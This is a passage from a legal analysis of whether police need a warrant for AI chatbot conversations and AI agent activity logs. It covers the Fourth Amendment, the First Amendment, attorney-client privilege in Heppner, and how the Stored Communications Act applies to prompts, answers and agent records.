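The government could answer by pointing to the word "use" in the majority opinion, where Kagan described sharing "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". A ChatGPT user may not want OpenAI's employees to see a prompt but certainly wants OpenAI's system to use it to produce an answer. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, in a 2026 practice advisory, reads the phrase as excluding mere processing by a technology company. That reading fits the case better, because people who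 turned on Location History also wanted Google to process their data, to show them past trips and suggest places to visit. "Use" must therefore mean something more than running the service the customer asked for.

Another reply is that Hoffa risked a particular person choosing to betray him, whereas a company that obeys a court order makes no such choice. But Miller's banks were also answering subpoenas, and the Court still applied the misplaced-trust reasoning to them. The fact that no human reads most chats is not enough either, because the Court in *Smith* treated automatic switching equipment as the equivalent of a telephone operator. These replies would persuade a judge who already wanted to confine *Miller* and *Smith* to their facts, but a lower court cannot disregard either case.

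Under Justice Gorsuch's property theory, a chat log's protection depends on whose property it is. A letter ordinarily belongs to the recipient once it arrives, and that comparison would favor the provider's claim to the log. But users can normally reread, export and delete their chats, the same powers that led Gorsuch to treat Location History as Chatrie's property. OpenAI's terms have also long assigned ownership of prompts and answers to the user, as between the user and the company. Gorsuch did not think Google's permission to use the data for its own purposes changed the result, because a tenant can object to a search of a house that someone else owns. Users with less control over their chats would have a weaker claim.

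A hostile court might also exploit a gap in Kagan's wording. She wrote about the ordinary things that "cell-phone users" do, but many people use chatbots on a laptop. It would be strange if the Constitution protected an account when its owner used it on a phone but not on a laptop. Gorsuch made a related complaint, asking whether the majority meant to exempt anything shared through smartphone apps. The holding does not require courts to disregard the device, though a court that wants to follow the reasoning probably will.

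### Terms of service, training, advertising and human review

OpenAI has made a version of the contract objection. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued that a user could not sue over disclosure because she had accepted terms and a privacy policy saying that her prompts might go to third parties. That was a civil dispute about what the company may do with her data, but a prosecutor could similarly argue that someone who agrees to such disclosure gives up any expectation of privacy.

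Older cases suggest that people can keep Fourth Amendment protection even when a business has limited access to their rooms or messages. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, even though guests expect staff to come in and clean. The Sixth Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Warshak* to a provider's limited right to look at customers' email. Google's warning that it might share location data with law enforcement also did not change the outcome in *Chatrie*.

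The Sixth Circuit left open the possibility that a subscriber agreement could defeat an expectation of privacy if the company announced an intention to audit, inspect and monitor its customers' email. AI providers that check every conversation for breaches of their rules come closer to this than an ordinary email company does. But under Kerr's view of contracts, a company could not remove users' Fourth Amendment rights by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

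A provider's use of conversations for training and advertising does little to distinguish them from Location History, which Google also used to improve its apps and target advertisements. Training does add the risk that a model might reproduce part of a user's text for someone else. But a possible occasional leak is very different from publication, and a user who has opted out of training can reasonably argue that the risk doesn't apply to them.

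Human review is a bigger problem for users' Fourth Amendment claims, because the Court in *Miller* relied on the fact that bank employees saw the customer's records in the ordinary course of business. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* reports that Google warns its chatbot users not to enter "confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action, filed in September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside contractors read conversations without users' consent. Users who did not know about human review can hardly have accepted its risks, but a user who typed a secret despite seeing a clear warning has a weaker claim to protection.

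Even then, the possibility that a reviewer will read a small sample does not open every conversation to the police. Telephone operators could once listen to calls, but the Court in *Katz* still protected what callers said. The Perkins Coie panel thought the user's Fourth Amendment claim would weaken as more companies handled the data, for example when a chatbot passes a conversation to third-party plug-ins.

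### Conflicting rulings on search queries

A search engine is the closest thing to a chatbot that courts have considered. Users send a question to a company, the company uses the text to produce results, and nobody else receives it. Courts have disagreed about whether those queries are private.

In *People v. Seymour* (2023), police investigating a deadly house fire asked Google who had searched for the address. The Colorado Supreme Court held that people have a protected privacy interest in their search histories. Suarez and Mieczkowski caution that the court based this on Colorado's constitution and noted that federal courts often reject the same claim under the third-party doctrine. The court also found that copying the defendant's search history was a seizure because it meaningfully interfered with his possession of it, a finding Gorsuch cited in *Chatrie*. A user could make the same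 argument about chats without proving any expectation of privacy.

Pennsylvania's highest court took the opposite view of privacy in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, and Alito's remark about Google searches in his *Chatrie* dissent is consistent with that view. The *Chatrie* majority did not list search queries among private materials, but it did not exclude them either.

*Kurtz* is a problem for chatbot users because the addressee objection applies equally to search engines and chatbots. A user could argue that a conversation is longer and more personal than a few keywords, but many prompts are search queries written as full sentences. The defense lawyers' association agrees that prompts do not differ materially from keyword searches, but argues that both deserve protection and that lawyers should reopen adverse rulings after *Chatrie*. Its argument is stronger because looking something up is one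 of the most ordinary uses of a phone, and *Kurtz* came before the Supreme Court rejected the idea that ordinary uses amount to sharing.

### Chats as expression

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, gives users a separate argument. People use chatbots to read about politics, draft essays and try out opinions they might not say aloud. EFF argues that they will do less of this if they think the government can read their conversations.

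In *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), officers with a warrant for Communist literature took about 2,000 items from a man's home in San Antonio. The Supreme Court held the warrant invalid and said that a warrant to seize books for the ideas they contain must describe them with "scrupulous exactitude". *Seymour* applied this standard to search history. A warrant for all of a suspect's chats about religion would have difficulty meeting it, but a warrant for chats about a particular fraud in a particular month might meet it.

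The First Amendment argument mostly narrows warrants and does not determine whether police need one. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Court allowed police with a warrant to search even a student newspaper's offices for photographs of a violent demonstration. But the First Amendment can also limit a subpoena. In 1998 a federal judge required Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel investigating President Clinton, to show a compelling need before he could get Monica Lewinsky's purchase records from a bookstore.

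Suarez and Mieczkowski suggest that the First Amendment may provide the stronger challenge to a demand for chats. That challenge is clearly useful if a court holds that the third-party doctrine applies, but it is less certain which chats it covers. A question about a banned book is plainly expressive, but a request to fix a spreadsheet is much less so. The exclusionary rule developed as a remedy for Fourth Amendment violations, so a defendant who won only on First Amendment grounds might be unable to keep the chats out of a trial.

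### Heppner and the difference between privilege and privacy

The best-known ruling on AI conversations did not decide a Fourth Amendment question. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was a finance executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena, he had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and seized papers and devices containing about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

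In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither of two legal protections applied to documents Heppner had written using Claude. Heppner's lawyers said that the documents contained information they had given him, that he had written them in order to talk to his lawyers, and that he had later shared them with his lawyers. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff found that Claude is not a lawyer, which he considered enough to defeat Heppner's claim of privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy said the company collected prompts and answers, trained Claude on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". He thought the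 purpose of the exchanges was a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, like an accountant whom a lawyer hires to help with a case.

The work product doctrine protects material that a lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, prepares for expected litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Other judges have been more willing to apply it. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records, Ruling AI Logs Are Protected* (2026) describes a New York state decision that blocked a civil subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and work product.

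Privilege can keep a document from the government even when officers have a valid warrant, while the Fourth Amendment usually only requires officers to justify a search before they carry it out. Police need a warrant to enter a bedroom and take a diary, for instance, even though the diary is not privileged. Because privilege permanently withholds relevant evidence, judges interpret it narrowly, and a person can lose it by sharing the information with one outsider. If sharing also ended Fourth Amendment protection, an email to a friend would have none.

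Rakoff did not have to consider whether agents needed a warrant, because they had one and Heppner's lawyers did not challenge it. The documents also came from Heppner's home, so even a ruling that Anthropic's copies had no protection would not have allowed agents to enter without a warrant and take his copies.

Prosecutors will still quote the passage in which Rakoff cited another judge's statement that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to a company and that the company retains in the normal course of business. That statement is very close to the language of *Miller*, but it comes from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, where the judge was deciding whether the company had to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chat logs. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) explains that the logs were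 de-identified and that the dispute was about civil discovery. The judge was weighing the relevance of anonymous records against users' privacy, not deciding whether police may read a named person's chats without a warrant.

Commentators have sometimes blurred the distinction. The law firm McGuireWoods wrote that *Heppner* found no reasonable expectation of privacy in the prompts and answers, but Rakoff's phrase was "reasonable expectation of confidentiality". Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) took the copyright orders to mean that people who voluntarily submit text to an AI company should not expect it to stay private, but added that *Chatrie* could change this. Both *Heppner* and the copyright order came before *Chatrie*.

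Later disputes have also not reached the constitutional question. Richard Kim, a former chief executive accused of misusing investors' money, tried to block a warrant to OpenAI, arguing that his chats would expose his defense strategy. Matthew Russell Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reported that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that she then refused to quash the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items.

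In civil lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a US federal judge refused to let OpenAI keep the shooter's chat logs secret. The ruling concerned access to records already in a civil case, so it does not establish that police could have demanded them without a warrant. Kyla Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, treats the ruling as a lesson about what users can expect, which is sound as practical advice.

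### Four harder cases

Someone who selects a temporary chat may have a stronger claim to privacy, because they have done more than most users to show that they expect it. The government might compare the deleted conversation to garbage, since the Supreme Court held in *California v. Greenwood* (1988) that police may search trash bags left at the curb. But passersby can't open a deleted chat on OpenAI's servers as they could a trash bag. A copy of the chat may still exist for police to find, however. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that the judge in the copyright case refused to reconsider an order preserving ChatGPT's outputs, and accepted the inference that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

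A user who posts a link to a conversation on a public website has knowingly exposed it, and an officer who clicks the link has not conducted a search. The rest of the account stays private, including any later messages the link does not show. A link sent to one friend is a harder case. The friend can pass it to the police, just as Partin reported on Hoffa. But sharing a conversation with a friend does not normally give the police access to the user's own copy, so officers should still need a warrant to get the conversation from the provider.

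A company that gives its staff a chatbot can usually read their conversations and can agree to let police see them. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the Ninth Circuit found that an employee had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his locked office and the computer inside, but that his employer could validly consent to a search of the computer. The employee may have a stronger privacy claim if police go to the AI provider without the employer's agreement. Business contracts often promise confidentiality and rule out training on customers' data, so several objections to a consumer's claim do not apply. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that such promises could also affect legal privilege.

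Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or romantic partner, and people tell them things they would tell nobody else, so their logs may be the most revealing of all. The comparison with the misplaced-trust cases still fails, although it is closer here than for other chatbots because the user is confiding in someone, or at least feels that way. Hoffa trusted a man who could decide to go to the authorities, while the companion is a character produced by software and cannot make that decision. The user's relationship with the company is much like that of a person who keeps a diary in an online document with the company that hosts it.

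*Chatrie* should defeat any government argument that people don't need AI companions to take part in modern society, because the Court refused to decide app by app which services are indispensable. But the Fourth Amendment would probably not protect a suspect who confided in a companion run by undercover police, because the suspect would have misplaced their trust, as Hoffa did when he confided in a government informant.

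## What the Stored Communications Act requires for prompts and answers

An investigator who wants a chat log from an AI provider will normally start with the Stored Communications Act (SCA), whatever courts decide about the Fourth Amendment. Congress passed the Act in 1986 partly because it doubted that the Constitution protected data on somebody else's computer. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee warned that such data might have "no constitutional privacy protection" because a third party controlled it. The Act therefore applies even to users who have no reasonable expectation of privacy. It also gives investigators and company lawyers a rule to follow before any dispute reaches a judge, and following it keeps the good-faith exception available to prosecutors.

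The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in an Oregon murder case, describes the Act's three main parts. Section 2701 prohibits breaking into stored communications, section 2702 limits what providers may disclose, and section 2703 sets out how a government can compel disclosure.

### Two kinds of provider

The Act covers two kinds of service, both modeled on the computing industry of the 1980s. An electronic communication service (ECS) lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email service does. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. Businesses then paid such services to store files or run payrolls that their own machines could not handle. One company can provide both kinds of service, and its status can differ from one piece of data to another.

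ChatGPT fits the description of an RCS fairly well, because the user sends text to a remote computer that processes it and stores the result. ChatGPT is less clearly an ECS. In the early 2000s, federal courts held that Amazon and the airline JetBlue did not become ECS providers just by exchanging messages with customers online. A court could similarly see OpenAI as a participant in the conversation, not the service that carries it. The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of service, but acknowledged that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI with Google and Verizon among the companies subject to the 1986 law.

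### What a subpoena, a court order and a warrant each reach

Section 2703, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, protects content held by an electronic communication service (ECS) more strongly than content held by a remote computing service (RCS). The government needs a warrant for content that an ECS has held "in electronic storage" for 180 days or less. For older content, or content held by an RCS, it can either get a warrant or notify the user and then use a subpoena or a 2703(d) order. It can delay that notice for 90 days at a time if, for example, telling the user might endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. The 180-day limit made some sense when storage was expensive and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned.

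The government can use a subpoena to get only a fixed list of basic subscriber information. For other non-content records, it needs at least a 2703(d) order, unless the user consents. The rules apply to an AI account roughly as follows.

| Legal process | What the Act allows | Examples from an AI account |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Basic subscriber information | Name, payment details, IP addresses, session times, type of plan |
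| 2703(d) order | Basic subscriber information and other non-content records | Features used, device data, ads shown |
| Subpoena or 2703(d) order, with notice to the user | Content over 180 days old or held by an RCS | Old chats and stored uploads, though the Fourth Amendment may require more |
| Warrant | Content of any age, and all non-content | Prompts, answers, uploads, saved memory |

The Constitution can require more than the Act does, as courts held for phone location records in *Carpenter* and for email in *Warshak*. According to a 2016 House committee report, the Justice Department responded to *Warshak* by using warrants for email in all criminal cases and made this its policy in 2013.

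The text of the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant only for recent content in an electronic communication service's electronic storage. For everything else, the warrant requirement comes from *Warshak*, official policy and the companies' insistence. Pfefferkorn writes that the Act requires a warrant for prompts and answers, which so far is accurate as a description of what investigators do, but goes further than the text.

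### Prompts and answers as "contents"

The Act's protection for content covers a chatbot prompt only if the prompt is the content of a communication. The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and an electronic communication as a transfer of writing, images, data and the like. The second definition doesn't mention a human recipient, so a user could cite it if a prosecutor argued that nobody communicates with a computer program.

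Pell and Salgado (2026) make this argument from the Act's history in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*. Stephanie Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado directed Google's work on law enforcement requests for 13 years. They argue that Congress knew people would upload data purely for their own use, to store it or have a computer process it, and meant the Act to cover those uploads. A prompt is a modern example of such an upload. Pfefferkorn reaches the same conclusion from the rulings on web browsing.

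Pfefferkorn thinks the model's answer is as plainly content as the prompt. The Act's provisions on remote computing services (RCS) give her some support, because they extend to material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent. In 1986 that might have meant a finished payroll, but it describes an AI model's answer equally well. This wording also weakens the argument that answers are merely the company's business records.

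Some records are harder to classify. If an automated safety check labels a conversation "self-harm", the label reveals what the user was writing about, so it arguably concerns the substance of the communication. But a company could also regard it as an internal record about an account. The titles that chatbots give to conversations raise the same problem, since a title such as "Withholding rent from landlord" discloses much of what the user asked.

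### Whether a chat history is in electronic storage

Even if a prompt is content and OpenAI is an ECS, the warrant rule in section 2703(a) applies only to communications in "electronic storage". The Act limits that term to temporary storage on the way to delivery and storage "for purposes of backup protection". A prompt reaches the model within moments, which ends any delivery, so the rule covers the saved conversation only if it is a backup.

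Courts disagreed about which stored messages count as backups under the Act long before chatbots existed. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that emails left on a server after delivery were backups, since the user might need to download them again. The Fourth Circuit took a similarly broad view in *Hately v. Watts* (2019). But the *Theofel* court also suggested that messages are not backups if the remote service is the only place where the user keeps them, as is the case for most people's ChatGPT history.

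Pell and Salgado point out that, under a narrower reading, content loses the protection of section 2703(a) once the user has opened it. This would especially weaken protection for chatbot conversations, because users normally read answers as they appear. Almost every saved conversation would then fall under the weaker rules for remote computing services (RCS), which let the government obtain content with a subpoena and notice to the user from the first day of storage.

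### What training and advertising do to the Act's protection

The rules for remote computing services apply only to content that the company holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services", and only if the customer has not authorized it to access the content to provide any other service. An AI provider that trains models on conversations or uses them to choose advertisements may not meet these conditions.

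A California appeals court applied the test strictly in *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024). Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother, had subpoenaed the brother's accounts from Snap and Meta, hoping to show that the brother had been violent. Both companies replied that the Act barred them from disclosing content to a defendant. The court held that the Act did not apply because the companies' terms let them use customers' content for their own business purposes. Snap's terms, for example, allowed it to analyze content to improve its services and develop new ones, which is close to how AI companies use conversations for training.

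On this reasoning, the Act might protect a business customer whose contract rules out training but not someone on a free plan with advertising. A user could gain protection by switching off a setting. A court cannot ignore the word "solely" in the statute, though nothing suggests that Congress wanted privacy to depend on such details.

AI providers can still reasonably defend training under the clause. The test is whether the company may access content to provide a service other than storage or processing. Producing an answer is processing, and a company could argue that training improves that same service. Advertising is harder to defend this way because the company is then also providing a service to advertisers.

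The court's treatment of ECS content is more doubtful. The definition of electronic storage requires a backup purpose but, unlike the RCS clause, does not say "solely". The court accepted that the companies kept messages partly as backups for users, but found that having a second purpose removed the protection. In its *Petition for Review*, Snap argued that content remains in electronic storage even if the company also uses it for other purposes, and that the ruling conflicts with decisions of the Ninth and Fourth Circuits. In a letter with the Center for Democracy & Technology, EFF (2024) called the ruling a break with nearly 40 years of precedent. Pell and Salgado (2024) were equally critical in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*.

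The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the case, and the parties finished their briefs in January 2025, according to the law firm GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. No decision has been reported. Until the court rules, the appeals court's ruling does not bind other California courts, but it remains the most detailed court analysis of the problem.

The federal government also has reason to prefer a broader reading of the Act. In the Oregon case, David Ayon-Urbano, who claimed self-defense, subpoenaed Meta for Instagram messages from accounts he believed belonged to the man he was accused of killing and to a witness. The Justice Department supported Meta, arguing that the Act prohibited the company from complying. That position is hard to reconcile with the *Snap* ruling, because Meta depends on advertising revenue. If the Act binds Meta, prosecutors will have trouble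 arguing that advertising puts an AI provider outside it. In June 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed the petition in *State of Oregon v. David Ayon-Urbano* (2026) without deciding the issue, and expressly left open whether the parties were right about what the Act prohibits.

If courts applied the *Snap* reasoning to chatbots, users would lose the Act's protection, but investigators would not automatically get conversations with a subpoena. The court in *Snap* noted that California law and federal case law both generally require a warrant. The federal cases are *Warshak* and its successors, which no court has yet applied to a chatbot, so users would depend on an unsettled constitutional argument. They would also lose the Act's general bar on disclosing content to private litigants, so an opponent in a divorce or employment dispute could ask the provider directly for their chats.

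### What investigators and companies do in practice

Federal agents have so far acted as though the Act applies and they need a warrant. When Homeland Security investigators tried to identify a ChatGPT user from a known prompt in 2025, they cited in their affidavit the parts of section 2703 on electronic storage, remote computing and customer records, but did not specify which kind of provider OpenAI was. Pfefferkorn treats the citations as a concession that the Act covers AI companies, but admits that the agent may have copied a standard paragraph from an email warrant.

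In January 2026, the FBI obtained a warrant for conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, agents were investigating a man accused of harassing and threatening a woman's husband. They received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The FBI also alleged that the man had used Grok to write a complaint about the husband to the husband's employer. Unlike the investigators in the OpenAI case, the agents already knew whose account they wanted. The warrant remains sealed, so the public doesn't know whether it cited the Act.

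Court Watch reported that the warrant went to X, the social network through which many people use Grok, while Pfefferkorn describes it as a warrant to xAI. The difference could matter because the two have published different rules. X's *Guidelines for law enforcement* require a search warrant for the contents of communications. xAI, which now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI, still asks only for "appropriate legal process" and has no separate rule for content.

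Anthropic also uses general language on its help page, which refers to "valid legal process" and gives a subpoena and a warrant as examples. It adds that it will usually send agencies seeking a business customer's data to that customer first. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) is more specific. It requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, and asks agencies to identify the account unambiguously and state the period they want.

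A company with a general policy of requiring "appropriate" process may mean whatever the law requires for each kind of data, so it may still refuse to hand over content for a subpoena. But the law is uncertain here, and a company that has publicly committed to requiring a warrant has less room to accept something weaker when an agency presses it.

### Preservation requests and secrecy orders

OpenAI accepts preservation requests under Section 2703(f). Each request lasts 90 days and can be renewed once, and an agency can make one without a judge's approval or probable cause. If the tenant deletes her conversation about the heating, a request that arrives a week later can keep it from being erased after 30 days. The agency still needs the proper legal process to read the preserved copy.

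Critics argue that copying an account for the government is itself a seizure. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), partly because the user could still access his account. But the broader view of seizure in *Seymour*, which Justice Gorsuch cited in *Chatrie*, gives defendants a reason to raise the issue again. Many will not know that their account was copied, since OpenAI promises notice of a preservation request only "when circumstances warrant".

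A judge can also issue a non-disclosure order, which bars a provider from telling the user about a demand for data. Section 2705(b) allows this if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardize an investigation. The Act sets no maximum length for these orders. Microsoft sued over this in 2016, saying that it had received nearly 2,600 of them in 18 months and that more than two-thirds had no end date. In 2017, the Justice Department told prosecutors to ask for no more than a year in most cases.

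Only the provider can realistically fight a secrecy order, because the user does not know about it, and a provider that withholds data during the fight can be fined. In 2023 Twitter held back data from Donald Trump's account while it contested an order not to tell him about a warrant. A federal appeals court upheld both the order and a $350,000 fine for missing the warrant's deadline. OpenAI says it will notify users once a secrecy order expires, but by then the government may have had the conversations for months.

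### What a user can do when someone breaks the Act

If an AI provider knowingly or intentionally violates the Act by giving police the tenant's prompts in response to an informal email, she can sue under section 2707. The Act sets minimum damages of $1,000, though some courts require proof of actual loss first. A separate provision allows suits against the federal government for willful violations, with minimum damages of $10,000. However, a provider has a complete defense if it relied in good faith on a warrant, court order, grand jury subpoena or statutory authorization. This defense covers most cases in which agents present defective paperwork.

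The Act does not provide for keeping chats out of a criminal trial, which is the remedy a defendant usually wants. Under Section 2708, the Act's listed remedies are the only ones for violations that do not also breach the Constitution. If investigators used a subpoena where the Act required a warrant, a defendant seeking to exclude the chats must therefore also prove a Fourth Amendment violation and overcome any good-faith argument. California's statute lets defendants in its courts seek suppression, and Pell and Salgado want Congress to add a similar remedy to the federal Act.

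## What changes when the record is an AI agent's activity

A chat log consists almost entirely of what the user typed, uploaded or received as an answer. An agent log can also include parts of her inbox, her calendar and her account at a clinic, even if she typed only one sentence.

Two recent consumer products create logs of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents each with a browser and a computer in the cloud. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, was already attracting a lot of attention.

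These agents also act without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a TV the user bought weeks ago and prepares a refund request for her approval. The dot must already have details of what she bought, where and for how much. OpenAI limits this unprompted research to tools that can read but not change anything, which prevents unwanted actions but does not make the log smaller.

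### One medical appointment

Suppose the tenant with asthma tells her dot to book a doctor's appointment this week and pay the fee. The dot finds a referral in her email, checks her calendar, opens the clinic's website and asks her to sign in. It then picks a time and, once she approves, pays $40. Judging by OpenAI's help pages and how websites and card payments usually work, the errand could leave these records.

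| Record | Who holds a copy | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction and her approval of the payment | OpenAI | Content |
| Emails the dot searched and opened | Her email host, the senders, OpenAI | Content |
| Calendar entries for the week | Her calendar host, OpenAI | Content |
| Sign-in to the clinic's website | The clinic (access log), OpenAI (cookies) | Non-content |
| Pages visited and screenshots of them | OpenAI; the clinic has the originals | Content, though courts may treat web addresses differently |
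| The appointment | The clinic, OpenAI, her calendar host | Business record at the clinic, content in the agent log |
| The $40 payment | Her card issuer, the clinic, OpenAI | Business record at the card issuer and clinic, disputed in the agent log |
| List of steps with times | OpenAI | Mixed |
| Saved memory that she has asthma | OpenAI | Content |

The categories are predictions, since no court is known to have classified an agent log. The list of steps is the hardest to classify. An entry showing that the dot opened a website at 10:42 resembles a phone record, while one showing that it searched her email for "inhaler" reveals what she was looking for. Web addresses raise the same difficulty. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that addresses showing which Facebook page a user had been viewing were not content, but suggested that an address containing search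 terms could be content.

Because the dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, the clinic's access log would also normally show a data center's IP address instead of the one for the tenant's home connection. An investigator who wanted to trace the visit from that address would have to ask OpenAI.

### What agents record and for how long

ChatGPT dots have an Activity view, where users can open a task and see each step the dot took. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security guide based on OpenAI's help pages, recommends checking the view once a week.

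ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has withdrawn, shows how detailed the underlying record can be. It took screenshots of its browser window, except while the user had taken control to type something sensitive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the screenshots and browsing history stayed in the conversation until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A limited number of staff could view them for purposes that included legal matters. The compliance logs OpenAI provided to employers included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, so an investigator who went to the employer would have learned less than one who went to OpenAI.

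The 90-day period for that product was longer than OpenAI's usual 30 days. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) counts "data from connected services" as user content, along with prompts and uploaded files. On that basis, an email that a dot fetches is subject to the same retention rule as the instruction that led the dot to fetch it. OpenAI also revised its description of browser data collection in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies. The revised description covers the browser inside OpenAI's app and no longer mentions its separate Atlas browser.

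OpenAI warns that a saved memory can remain after a user deletes the chat it came from. Users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", according to a help page that Xcelcor quotes, and turning off memory does not erase what the dot already has. On personal plans, the setting that allows training also covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps, although OpenAI excludes some sources. A court that followed the *Snap* ruling could therefore find that training removes the Stored Communications Act's protection from an entire agent log.

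Signed-in sessions also outlast the errand. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the sign-in form sends the tenant's password straight to the remote browser, and that the model cannot see it and ChatGPT does not store it. But the browser stays signed in to the clinic until the session expires or she clears the cookies. Those cookies could let whoever holds them into her account, so a broadly worded warrant to OpenAI might give officers a way in. Having the cookies should not authorize officers to use them. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court compared reading someone's cloud data through a seized phone to finding a key in a suspect's pocket and using it to search a house.

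### The agent's copy and the original

Fourth Amendment protection for the same information can depend on who holds it. Police need a warrant to take a bank statement from someone's desk, but they can get the same figures from the bank with a subpoena. Whether OpenAI's record of the appointment is protected therefore depends on the tenant's relationship with OpenAI, not on the clinic's record.

The government could argue that connecting an inbox to a dot is like forwarding the emails to a friend, who is free to pass them on. But the tenant is using software to go through her own mail, not choosing a new reader in the ordinary sense, and in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court observed that storing data on a company's servers instead of the user's device "makes no real difference to the user". Her case is stronger if the dot searches her inbox overnight on its own initiative, because she has then done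 even less to share those particular emails than Chatrie did to share his location. However, she did choose to connect the inbox, and a judge who agreed with Kerr about optional features would treat that choice as decisive.

*Couch v. United States* (1973), which involved a human assistant, is a good precedent for the government. A restaurant owner had given her business records to an accountant, and the Supreme Court let the tax authorities obtain them. It found little expectation of privacy in papers handed to an accountant, because the client knows that much of what they contain must go into a tax return. *Miller* relied on *Couch* three years later. The best ground for distinguishing *Couch* is this duty to disclose, since an agent's user doesn't have to report a medical appointment to the government. A court that ignored this difference could treat an agent as another assistant whom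 the user chose to trust.

When an agent's log copies a bank or medical record, the statute that protects the original often does not protect the copy. The Right to Financial Privacy Act restricts what federal agencies can get from a financial institution, and OpenAI does not become a financial institution merely because its agent read a bank page. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds clinics, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them, but normally does not cover an agent that works for the patient.

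The tenant loses less from this than it might seem. HIPAA allows a clinic to answer a grand jury subpoena, but OpenAI would demand a warrant for the same fact if it classified the log entry as content. An investigator who only wanted to confirm the appointment would do better to ask the clinic. The agent log is more useful if the investigator wants to know why the tenant made the appointment, or doesn't yet know which clinic to ask.

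The Stored Communications Act also has a gap that hardly affects chatbots. Its rules for remote computing cover content that the company received "by means of electronic transmission from" the customer, or created by processing what the customer sent. These rules cover a chatbot conversation because the customer sends the prompt and the company creates the answer by processing it. But OpenAI received the clinic's web page from the clinic and the referral from the email host. A court could reasonably treat everything the dot fetched as the product of processing the tenant's instruction, which is how she would understand the errand. A prosecutor could reply that she did not send the fetched page and that OpenAI did not create it for her.

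### Purchases

Constitutional protection is weakest for the payment. The card issuer's record of the $40 charge is the kind of record at issue in *Miller*, whether a person or software entered the card number.

Protection for OpenAI's own copy may depend on the company's part in the sale. If the dot types the card number into the clinic's form, OpenAI is not a party to the transaction, and its log entry is more like a note in the tenant's own files. But OpenAI also facilitates some purchases within ChatGPT, and its Europe policy allows it to keep payment and transaction records for these purchases for accounting, disputes and regulation, even after the user deletes her data. Such a record documents the company's own dealings, as a bank's ledger does, and both of the Court's reasons in *Miller* would apply to it. Justice Alito's unanswered question about Amazon purchases is directly relevant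 here.

The payment details on the Act's list of subscriber information cover only how a customer pays for the provider's own service, in this case her ChatGPT subscription, so the list does not let investigators subpoena the clinic payment from OpenAI. This protects her little if she uses one card for everything. Investigators can get the card number with a subpoena to OpenAI and then identify the clinic with a subpoena to the card issuer, without showing probable cause for either.

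The card issuer's record would still show much less than the agent log. It would contain the clinic's name, the date and the amount, while the log could also include the referral, the symptoms the user described and the other clinics the agent considered.

### Records combined from several services

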